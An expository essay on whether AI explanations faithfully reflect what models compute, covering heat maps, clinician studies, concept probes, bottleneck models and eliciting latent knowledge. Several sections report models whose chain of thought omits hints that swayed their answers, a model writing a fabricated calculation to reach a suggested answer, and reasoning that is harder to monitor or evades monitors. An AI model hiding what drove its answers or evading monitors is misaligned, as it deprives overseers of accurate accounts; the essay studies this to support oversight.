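The simplest failure is to give a familiar reason instead of the real one. Suppose the lender's model refused the applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation cited her income. She finds a better-paid job, applies again, and the model refuses her again. Anyone with access to the model could have caught the error by raising the income in her file and seeing that the answer stayed the same.

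That check does not catch an explanation that is true but leaves out the unfamiliar or unwelcome reason. Signs of disease did influence the pneumothorax classifier that Kina and Petersen trained, but the chest drain influenced it more. An explanation that mentioned only the collapsed lung would be accurate, but it would give a radiologist no reason to expect the classifier to fail on a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung. To detect an omission, somebody has to hold the named reason fixed and see how much the answer can still change.

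An explanation can also use a familiar term for something other than what experts mean by it. For the pneumonia model that Weld describes, the explanation "this patient has asthma" identifies the right entry in the records, and deleting that entry would change the answer. But a doctor would read it as a warning, whereas in the model asthma stood for the disease together with the prompt treatment that usually followed, so it lowered the predicted risk. The two meanings differ only for a patient with asthma who has not had that treatment. A tool that matched an unnamed texture to the nearest term in radiology would cause the same kind of confusion, and a radiologist might need to see many cases to discover it.

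### A location without a description

A heat map doesn't name the features it highlights, so it can't give them the wrong name, but it leaves the viewer to supply one. LIME identifies a patch of the picture. When Fleisher writes that LIME can pick out features such as a cat's ears, "ears" is a person's description of what the patch contains. Greying out the patch removes its outline, brightness and texture together, so the test cannot show which of these the classifier used.

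A chest drain sits next to the collapsed lung it treats, so a network that detects the lung edge and one that detects the drain could produce much the same heat map. A radiologist who assumes the network detects the lung edge will take the map as confirmation, and so will a critic who suspects it detects the drain.

The husky photograph was an easier case because the dog and the snow were in different parts of the image, and everyone could see that the model should not have relied on the snow. When the features a model might be using overlap, a map of the important regions cannot show which one it used. Testing that requires changing one feature without changing the other.

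### What happens to people who see such explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that relies on the wrong information. In an online study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States assessed patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations of the predictions.

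| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two points of an eleven-point loss, and even this could have been chance. If explanations worked as a safeguard, they should have helped most here. The maps could have been faithful to the model and still failed, since a model's use of age would be hard to recognise from coloured regions on an X-ray. These were written cases, not patients on a ward, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller.

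Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared heat maps with written explanations, which can use the vocabulary of radiology. They asked 85 healthcare practitioners to assess chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. Written explanations made the practitioners rely on the system too much, and adding heat maps to the text reduced this overreliance. A fluent medical sentence may be the most persuasive form of explanation, which is a concern if the system produces it separately from the answer.

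A wrong explanation can do harm even when the answer is right. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied 160 people who did a task with AI advice. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people picked up faulty ways of doing the task, which affected their work after the AI was no longer available. In the two-cue example, the convincing explanations all cite H, a cue the expert already knows, so they would teach nothing false about the disease. But they would lead the expert to believe that the model relies on H, and so to expect it to be reliable wherever H is.

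Studies like these need a standard for appropriate reliance, which researchers often define as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is wrong. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* argues that this definition can be incoherent. The two-cue example shows one difficulty. When H and the model disagree, the model is right 69% of the time, so an expert with no other information should follow it in every such case. By the definition above, that reliance would be inappropriate in the 31% of these cases where the model is wrong. The drop in accuracy that Jabbour and colleagues measured does not depend on this definition.

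### Scoring explanations by whether experts agree

Because faithfulness is hard to measure, a developer may instead ask experts whether a model's explanations look right, or compare them with reasons experts have written down. The table below applies these checks to the model that copies S. The third row uses the version in which the expert knows three cues.

| Explanation | Cases where it fits what the expert knows | Cases where it names what decided the answer |
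|---|---|---|
| Always cites H | 74% | 0% |
| Names S | 0%, until the expert learns about S | 100% |
| Cites any of three known cues that supports the answer | 94% | 0% |

A developer who tried to raise the score would end up with the third kind of explanation and reject the only faithful one, even though the model had not changed. People who reward language models for explaining their answers convincingly create a similar incentive.

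A low score is ambiguous too. The explanation method may be poor, or it may be good and the model may use something that experts do not. The husky explanation was useful because it differed from any zoologist's reasons, and that difference would have given it a low score. Agreement with experts can be evidence about a model only after other tests have shown that the explanations are faithful to it.

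### Why even a faithful explanation needs an expert's own knowledge

A faithful explanation does not necessarily help an expert make better decisions. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a person might understand: the right answer in each case, the answer the model will give, and where the two differ. They found that each quantitative measure in existing studies relates to one of these three.

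Chen and colleagues write *f* for the function that gives the right answer, *g* for the model, and *z* for the error, which is 1 wherever *f* and *g* disagree. Most explanation methods calculate the explanation from *g* alone, so it can help people predict what the model will answer. Whether that answer is right also depends on *f*, and the explanation adds no information about *f* beyond what the answer already provides. Chen and colleagues assume here that the model's answer is the best it can give for that case, so the model holds no unused information that an explanation could bring out.

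People can learn more from an explanation only by comparing it with what they already believe about the task. Chen and colleagues call these beliefs *intuitions*. In diagnosing prostate cancer, they include where the prostate is and that dark areas are associated with tumours. If a heat map highlights an area outside the prostate, a doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Someone who does not know the anatomy learns only that the model responded to that area. Chen and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about such intuitions, explanations cannot enable a person and a model to do better together than either would alone.

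This makes the mismatch between experts and models harder to fix than it appears from the four-step argument. Suppose the expert is given a faithful explanation in terms of S and learns to recognise S. She can now predict every answer the model gives, but since she has no beliefs about S, she still cannot tell which 10% of the answers are wrong. Her own cue, H, is more helpful for this, because four-fifths of the model's errors fall in the 26% of cases where H points to a different answer, and she can find these cases without any explanation. An explanation in terms of H engages her intuitions, but she then applies them to a cue that played no part in the answer.

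Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they controlled what the supposed AI showed people. Participants agreed with its predictions more often when the experiment removed participants' intuitions about the task, and also when the explanation matched those intuitions. The researchers regard these results as support for the theory, not a direct test of it. The second result is a problem for explanations like the ones that cite H, because they match what the expert already believes but do nothing else well.

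The theory treats a person's intuitions as fixed while they look at a case. But over months of work, an expert who could recognise S and learned how each case turned out would form beliefs about when S is reliable. An explanation that named S would then help her somewhat to judge an answer.

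## Models that explain their own answers in human terms

An expert can learn about a cue like S from an explanation only if something names the cue, and the model itself is the obvious candidate. An X-ray classifier outputs only a score, but a language model can answer questions in ordinary sentences about how it reached an answer. It learned to write from human text, in which people describe how people do things, so its account of its own work may describe how a person would have reached the answer rather than how the model did.

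### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's internal activity into features, meaning patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and estimated how the features affected one another.

The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum, using features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating one for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

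The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it gives 95, but the trace showed the same parallel paths as before. The tracing method captures only part of what a network computes, so it could have missed a carrying step. But there is good evidence that the last-digit feature affects Claude's output. The feature was also active when Claude had to fill in the year of a journal citation. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

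Claude learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. Training rewarded any internal method that produced the right sum and rewarded explanations like those in the training text, but it never required the explanation to match the method. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, remarked in Scientific American that people may not know how they do sums in their heads either. The comparison is fair, but it casts doubt on people's accounts of their mental arithmetic without making Claude's account more believable.

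Claude's explanations can also be right. The same researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs, and asked Claude which other symptom a doctor should check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active inside the network before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. So its answer did depend on the diagnosis it gave as its reason, at least in this textbook case. A reader could not have told from the wording alone that this explanation was accurate and the one about carrying was not.

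### Training on experts' reasons

Some developers train a model to give reasons by showing it reasons that experts have written. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018) calls this approach TED, for "Teaching Explanations for Decisions". Each training example consists of an input *x*, the correct answer *y* and an expert's reason *e*. For a new input, the model produces both an answer and a reason. Experts will understand the reason because it comes from their own vocabulary.

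Codella and colleagues tried several versions. The simplest treats each combination of answer and reason as a single label, which any classifier can learn to predict. In another, one network has two outputs, one for the answer and one for the reason. A third version learns to place similar cases close together, then explains a new case with a weighted average of the reasons attached to its nearest neighbours. Its training loss for a pair of cases is:

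L = L(answer) + *w* × L(reason)

The first term is small when cases with similar answers are close together and cases with different answers are far apart. The second term measures the same thing for reasons, and the weight *w* sets how much the reasons count.

Neither term measures whether the answer depended on the stated reason. In the two-cue example, a network with two outputs could minimise its loss by using S for the answer and reporting H as the reason. Flipping S would then change the answer but not the reason. In 26% of cases the stated reason would support the opposite answer, which might alert someone to the problem. But if the experts had always written reasons that supported the correct answer, the network would learn to do the same, and these contradictions would disappear even though the answer still depended on S.

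The probabilities that Codella and colleagues set out to estimate leave this open too:

*p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*e* | *y*, *x*)

The joint probability of an answer *y* and an explanation *e*, given an input *x*, can be factored in two ways. The first, *p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*e* | *y*, *x*), describes rationalisation, in which the model produces an answer and then a reason that goes with it. The second, *p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*e* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *e*, *x*), describes producing the reason first and basing the answer on it. A model that does either can fit the training data perfectly.

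Codella and colleagues state openly that their approach tries to replicate a human user's reasoning, not to probe the model's. They define an explanation as extra information that a person can use to verify the output, and a medical argument can serve that purpose whether or not the model used it. They also expect users' trust to grow as explanations match the users' intuitions, but that trust would be misplaced if the model relied on S.

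A "reason" can also be defined loosely. In the skin cancer data, a non-expert had sorted 2,600 images of skin lesions into 47 groups, and the group number served as the explanation. A doctor could use the number to look up similar lesions, but it doesn't identify the feature that makes any of them look cancerous.

In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network called JOEL to detect fraud and to give the concepts a fraud analyst would use to justify each decision. Because few analysts had labelled transactions with such concepts, the team generated the first labels automatically by matching the output of older rule-based systems to a list of concepts. Corrections from experts then improved the predicted explanations by about 13.57%. This figure measures how well JOEL learned to predict the concepts, not whether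 its decisions depended on them. If JOEL had discovered a sign of fraud missing from the old rules, its explanations would have had no concept for it.

Learning to predict reasons can still change how a network produces its answers. Codella and colleagues found that it sometimes improved accuracy, perhaps because a network trained to output H must encode H and can then use it for the answer. To find out whether the network does use H this way, one would have to change H and check whether the answer changes.

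### Reporting what the model knows or what a person would believe

The difficulty remains even if we only want a model to report facts about the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and sensors to protect the diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, receives camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. The system then picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people.

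One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to represent this trick somewhere in its internal activity to predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond. To find out whether the diamond is still there, the owners add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions in plain language. They train the reporter on simple situations in which people can be sure of the answer.

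Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. Both the predictor and the human observer have a network of linked variables, and the observer's network is much like a domain model. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the observer has one for where the diamond is. A *direct translator* computes the observer's variable from the predictor's by checking which point contains the diamond. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage to infer what a person watching it would believe.

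In every situation people can check, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. But when the footage would fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The owners have no training examples of this kind because they could not label them correctly.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside mistakes in the labels, but such mistakes would make the problem worse. In the two-cue example, suppose experts label every case according to H and are wrong in 20% of them. A reporter that copies the experts matches every label, while one that gives the answer indicated by S matches only 74% of them, even though it is right more often. Training would therefore favour the reporter that copies the experts' mistakes.

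Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters as one remedy. A human simulator must contain a model of how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator only has to find a few concepts inside the predictor, so the penalty should favour the translator. Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The model of human reasoning stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, but translation may get harder. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, then even answering "how many people are in the room?" requires a long chain of definitions. At some point the translator becomes more complicated than the simulator, and the penalty favours the simulator.

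They acknowledge that this example is not very realistic. They want methods that will keep working however capable AI systems become, so they discard a method if they can think of one plausible case in which it fails. The counterexample therefore does not show that penalising complexity would fail for the models people use now. They were more hopeful about penalising computation, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

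They also consider teaching people more, so that human labels cover more situations. They object that training a network may be a cheaper way to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling science. A future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. People would then always know less than the model they were supposed to check.

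The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, later held a contest for new proposals. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator must answer both in the same way, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter could earn the reward without describing the difference correctly, by letting any internal difference between the two situations affect its answers, even one unrelated to the diamond.

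### Whether written reasoning mentions the cues that changed the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text could be more faithful than Claude's explanation of its sum, which came after the answer. The model processes each sentence it has written before producing the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer.

The researchers who traced Claude's addition found that its written steps sometimes match its internal calculation and sometimes do not. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it did calculate the root. The researchers also gave it a problem that involved multiplying 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, and told it that somebody had worked out the answer by hand as 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 internally, then wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as if it had calculated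 it. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude changed its written steps to reach that answer.

A simpler test is to plant a hint. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint makes the model change its answer to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where a hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

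Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, and a model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint. It was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that appealed to a user's opinion.

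These percentages depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. Another possible explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning. In either case, a person who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

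*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that cannot both have that answer, and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

A model may also fail to report that its own chain of thought influenced its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning, which reliably changed the answers. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reasoning in 35.3% of cases when it was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 14.2% and 1.0%. An explanation that a user requests afterwards can therefore be much less faithful than the chain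 of thought.

All the hints in these tests were short pieces of text that the model could have mentioned by copying a few words. A model that relied on an unnamed texture in an X-ray would have no words to copy, so these rates are weak evidence of whether a chain of thought would reveal that kind of cue.

An incomplete chain of thought can still help people monitor a model for unwanted behaviour, because they need warning signs, not a full account of the computation. But chains of thought may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the language model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to contain incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety rules less often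 than Sol overall. The overview still concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading the chain of thought.

A change in design could make this need more urgent. Astra is a *looped transformer*, a network that passes its internal activity through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing each word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed because they feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all. They were not necessarily worried that Astra's own reasoning was harder to monitor.

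### Training models to describe what tests have found inside them

A model learns to give textbook explanations because its training compares its explanations with what people write. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead took the correct explanations from tests on the model being explained. They trained language models to answer three kinds of question about this target model: what an internal feature responds to, how replacing part of the internal activity affects the output, and how removing part of the input affects the output.

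The last kind is the most relevant to planted hints. To find the correct answer, the team ran the target model on a question with a hint and again with the hint removed. They then trained an *explainer*, a second model or a copy of the target, to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In the two-cue example, an explainer that learned this well would report that the answer depends on S and not on H, even if no expert had counted S as evidence. Someone would still have to ask about S or the part of the input that contains it.

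For each internal feature, the team used an automated method to find the description that best predicted when the feature was active. They then tested whether explainers could describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, that they had not been trained on. The middle column below shows how closely the explainers' descriptions matched the reference ones. The last column shows how well their descriptions of the model's whole internal activity at one point in a text predicted where similar activity would occur. The explainers had never been trained on whole internal activity. Both scores are out of 100.

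| Explainer | Match with reference descriptions | Prediction of whole activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

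Training clearly helped the model describe its features, and the model did more than copy from similar examples. Li and colleagues found that models were also better than other models at explaining themselves on the questions about replaced activity and removed input, an advantage they call *privileged access*. However, a model closely related to the target described the target's features just as well, so the advantage seems to depend on how similar the explainer's internal activity is to the target's.

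*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with its own internal representations, while any other model first has to learn to translate them. On this view, the results are not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. That is a good reason not to call these models self-aware, but it does not make their descriptions less accurate. A radiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on a chest drain needs an answer that agrees with what happens when someone erases the drain from the image, whether or not the model introspects.

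Li and colleagues tested how well descriptions of features predicted each feature's activity, and even the reference descriptions scored only 43.3. These descriptions therefore left out much of what the features responded to, and an explainer trained on them will leave it out as well.

A model might also learn to give correct answers about itself without using its internal activity. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers asked a model to report how active one of its own neurons was at a particular word. If that neuron usually responds to words of that kind, the model could guess from the word alone. If someone changed the neuron's activity but not the text, the report would change only if the model was reading its own activity. The paper uses such interventions in training to make models less likely to answer without using the activity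 they are supposed to report.

Some internal activity may be much easier for a model to report than the rest. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a way to find the part of a model's activity that it is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

h(ℓ) is the activity at layer ℓ, and h(final) is the activity at the last layer, which the model converts into a score for each possible next word. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. The average covers a thousand texts, so J captures what the activity tends to make the model write across many contexts. Applying J to the activity at a given moment produces a ranked list of words.

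The lists often contained words that appeared in neither the input nor the output. For example, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 detecting a bug in code and identifying what a protein does from its sequence. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this part of the activity, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. They conclude that a model can report and reason with a small set of its representations, but cannot report a much larger amount of its processing.

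If that is right, a model could describe some of its reasoning accurately and still be unable to describe the rest. The last-digit lookup in Claude's addition might belong to the part it cannot report, though nobody has tested this. The method can also find only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, mostly words and parts of words, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. The vocabulary has no entry for a feature that experts have not named, such as an unnamed texture in breast tissue, so the method would miss it.

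## Measuring and enforcing reliance on domain concepts

When experts have a name for a concept, such as "bone spur" or "king safety", researchers can search a model for it. They can also build or train a model so that it has to use the concept.

### Finding a concept inside a network

A *linear probe* predicts whether a concept is present from a weighted sum of the outputs of one layer of a network. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might compute a concept that the network itself has not computed.

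Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended this into a test of whether the concept affects the answer. To define "striped", they collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activity in one layer. The *concept activation vector*, **v**, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. For a picture of a zebra, they then calculate:

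sensitivity = ∇*f*(**a**) · **v**

Here **a** is the layer's activity, and *f* is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into a score for "zebra". The gradient ∇*f*(**a**) lists how much the score would change if each number in **a** rose slightly. Multiplying it by **v** gives the effect of a small step in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra pictures for which this effect is positive.

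Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They used this check to reject an apparent finding that "dotted" mattered for classifying zebras.

They also tested the method on networks for which they could check what information each one relied on. They trained these networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and its accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the caption. The TCAV scores matched these results closely. Fifty people who saw heat maps for some of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important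 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The method showed that a network for grading diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 disagreed with doctors. At grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. It also tended to grade these grade 1 cases as 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

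The TCAV score can be misleading. It counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that very slightly raises the model's zebra score for every zebra picture gets the same result as one that decides the answer. A vector can also pick up whatever accompanies the concept in the examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. Similarly, a vector for "collapsed lung" built from ordinary hospital X-rays would probably point partly towards chest drains, and a high score would then reassure a radiologist even if the model was relying on the drains.

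### Chess concepts in a network that saw no human games

Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, so finding human concepts in them is not very surprising. It would be more surprising to find them in AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for concepts that people had written as code. Some came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that scores positions on features such as mobility, threats and king safety. The team added 116 more, such as whether a player has both bishops.

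They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from recorded games, for every layer and many stages of AlphaZero's training. A penalty limited each probe to a few of the 16,384 numbers in a layer. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets. If a probe does better on a later layer than on the raw board, the network has computed something that makes the concept easier to read.

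Many concepts passed this test. The probes' estimates of Stockfish's overall score reached an *r*² above 0.75 (1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average) midway through the trained network. Checkmate threats by the opponent became easier to read from layer to layer. Other concepts were readable in early layers and then faded, perhaps because the network had used them for an intermediate step. A few, many of them about pawns, were hard to read in any layer. They may still have been present, because a probe restricted to a few numbers can miss information spread across the chessboard.

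Some of the probes' largest errors also made sense. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function does not need to account for such captures, because another part of the program plays out exchanges of pieces before scoring. AlphaZero's network apparently had to account for them before they happened.

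These results suggest that a superhuman system can share some concepts with people. They do not show how much AlphaZero's play depends on those concepts, and finding concepts that people lack requires other methods.

### Testing whether the network uses the concept

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation. A probe for "the queen can be captured" might be detecting something else that usually occurs in the same positions. Even if the network does represent the concept, the rest of the network may not use it.

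To test whether a model relies on a concept, somebody has to change only that concept and see whether the model's chosen move or evaluation changes. In chess, this is sometimes impossible to do by editing the position. Suppose a queen is under attack from an enemy rook and also shields its own king from that rook. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so the edit changes both whether the queen is attacked and whether the king is in check.

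The alternative is to edit the network's activity along the direction that the probe reads. If the network's chosen move changes, and equally large edits in random directions do not change it, that is good evidence that the network uses what the probe found. McGrath and colleagues warn that such an edit may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, making its later calculations incoherent. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure largely avoids this problem because it captures the effect of only a tiny step, so it does not show what would happen if the concept were removed entirely.

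### Completeness

A list of concepts that each affect the answer may still leave out most of what the model does. To measure how much a list covers, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, replace a layer's activity with a reconstruction made only from the concept scores and let the rest of the network produce an answer. They train the reconstruction to make these answers as accurate as possible. Then:

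completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means the concepts are enough to recover all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing.

Suppose the model in the two-cue example encodes both cues but always gives the answer that S, the unknown cue, indicates. The model is right 90% of the time, and the expert's cue, H, is right 80% of the time, so H's completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. Flipping H would not change any of the model's answers, so an expert who took this score to mean that H accounts for three-quarters of the model's reasoning would be wrong. If the expert knew three independent cues like H, a majority vote among them would be right 89.6% of the time, and their completeness would be 0.99.

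The score is high because Yeh and colleagues' formula compares the recovered answers with the correct labels, and H and S are both evidence about those labels. Comparing the recovered answers with the model's own answers would only partly fix this. H agrees with the model in 74% of cases, so H's score would drop to (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48.

The error can also go the other way. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its yes-or-no concepts are present. Flipping any one concept changes the output. But someone who knows all the concepts except one can only guess the output, so a list that leaves out one concept has a completeness of 0.

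Yeh and colleagues also divide the score among the concepts on a list, using a method called ConceptSHAP. It averages how much each concept adds to the score over every possible order of adding the concepts. For a list containing H and S, ConceptSHAP would credit H with 0.375 and S with 0.625. H gets credit because it adds 0.75 whenever it comes first.

Completeness therefore measures whether the concepts are enough to match the model's accuracy, and only an intervention shows whether the model uses them. Completeness is still useful on its own. If three known cues have a completeness of 0.99, a hospital could replace the model with one that uses only those cues and lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

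### Building the concepts into the model

A *concept bottleneck model* is designed to reach its answer through concepts that experts have chosen. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents one model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and another that identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

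They trained the two parts in three ways. In *independent* training, the second part learns from the experts' own concept labels. In *sequential* training, it learns from the first part's predictions. In *joint* training, both parts learn together, and the loss is:

L = L(answer) + λ × L(concepts)

The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the answer. The table compares the results with those of a standard network trained only on the answers. Knee grades run from 0 to 3, and the table gives the root-mean-square error.

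| Training | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck models graded knee X-rays about as well as the standard network, which encoded the ten concepts less clearly. When Koh and colleagues used probes to read the concepts from the standard network, the average error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

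Knee arthritis is a favourable case, however, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the bottleneck excluded little valid information. If the label came from a biopsy or the patient's later outcome, the experts' concepts might not be enough to predict it.

The main attraction of the design is that an expert can correct the concepts the model predicts. If the model reports a bone spur and the radiologist sees that it is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept, and the second part of the model recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with those recorded in the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, and the simulation assumed that every correction was right.

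A bottleneck can also make a model less likely to rely on some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training and reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The standard network was wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the background predicted the attribute less reliably than the species. But 48.2% is far above the 19.9% in the table, and errors in the concepts roughly doubled too. A bottleneck controls only what the second part of the model receives, so the first part can use anything in the image to detect a concept. For instance, it might predict a collapsed lung from the presence of a chest drain.

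### When the concepts carry something else

A bottleneck model usually represents a concept as a number, such as 0.6 for "bone spur", and the number can carry more than the concept. Researchers call this *leakage*. Suppose a bottleneck for the two-cue task has H as its only concept. Joint training could produce these scores:

| Known cue H | Unknown cue S | Score shown for H | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
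| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Diseased |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | Healthy |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | Diseased |
| No | No | 0.1 | Healthy |

The score is above 0.5 exactly when H is present, so anyone who checks the concept will find it perfectly accurate. But the second part of the model can still work out S from the score, and S determines every answer. If a doctor sees 0.6, confirms that H is present and raises the score to 1, the answer may flip to "diseased", even though she and the model agreed about H. If she does this for every patient, S disappears from the scores and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Koh and colleagues saw something similar with the knees. When they set λ very low, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

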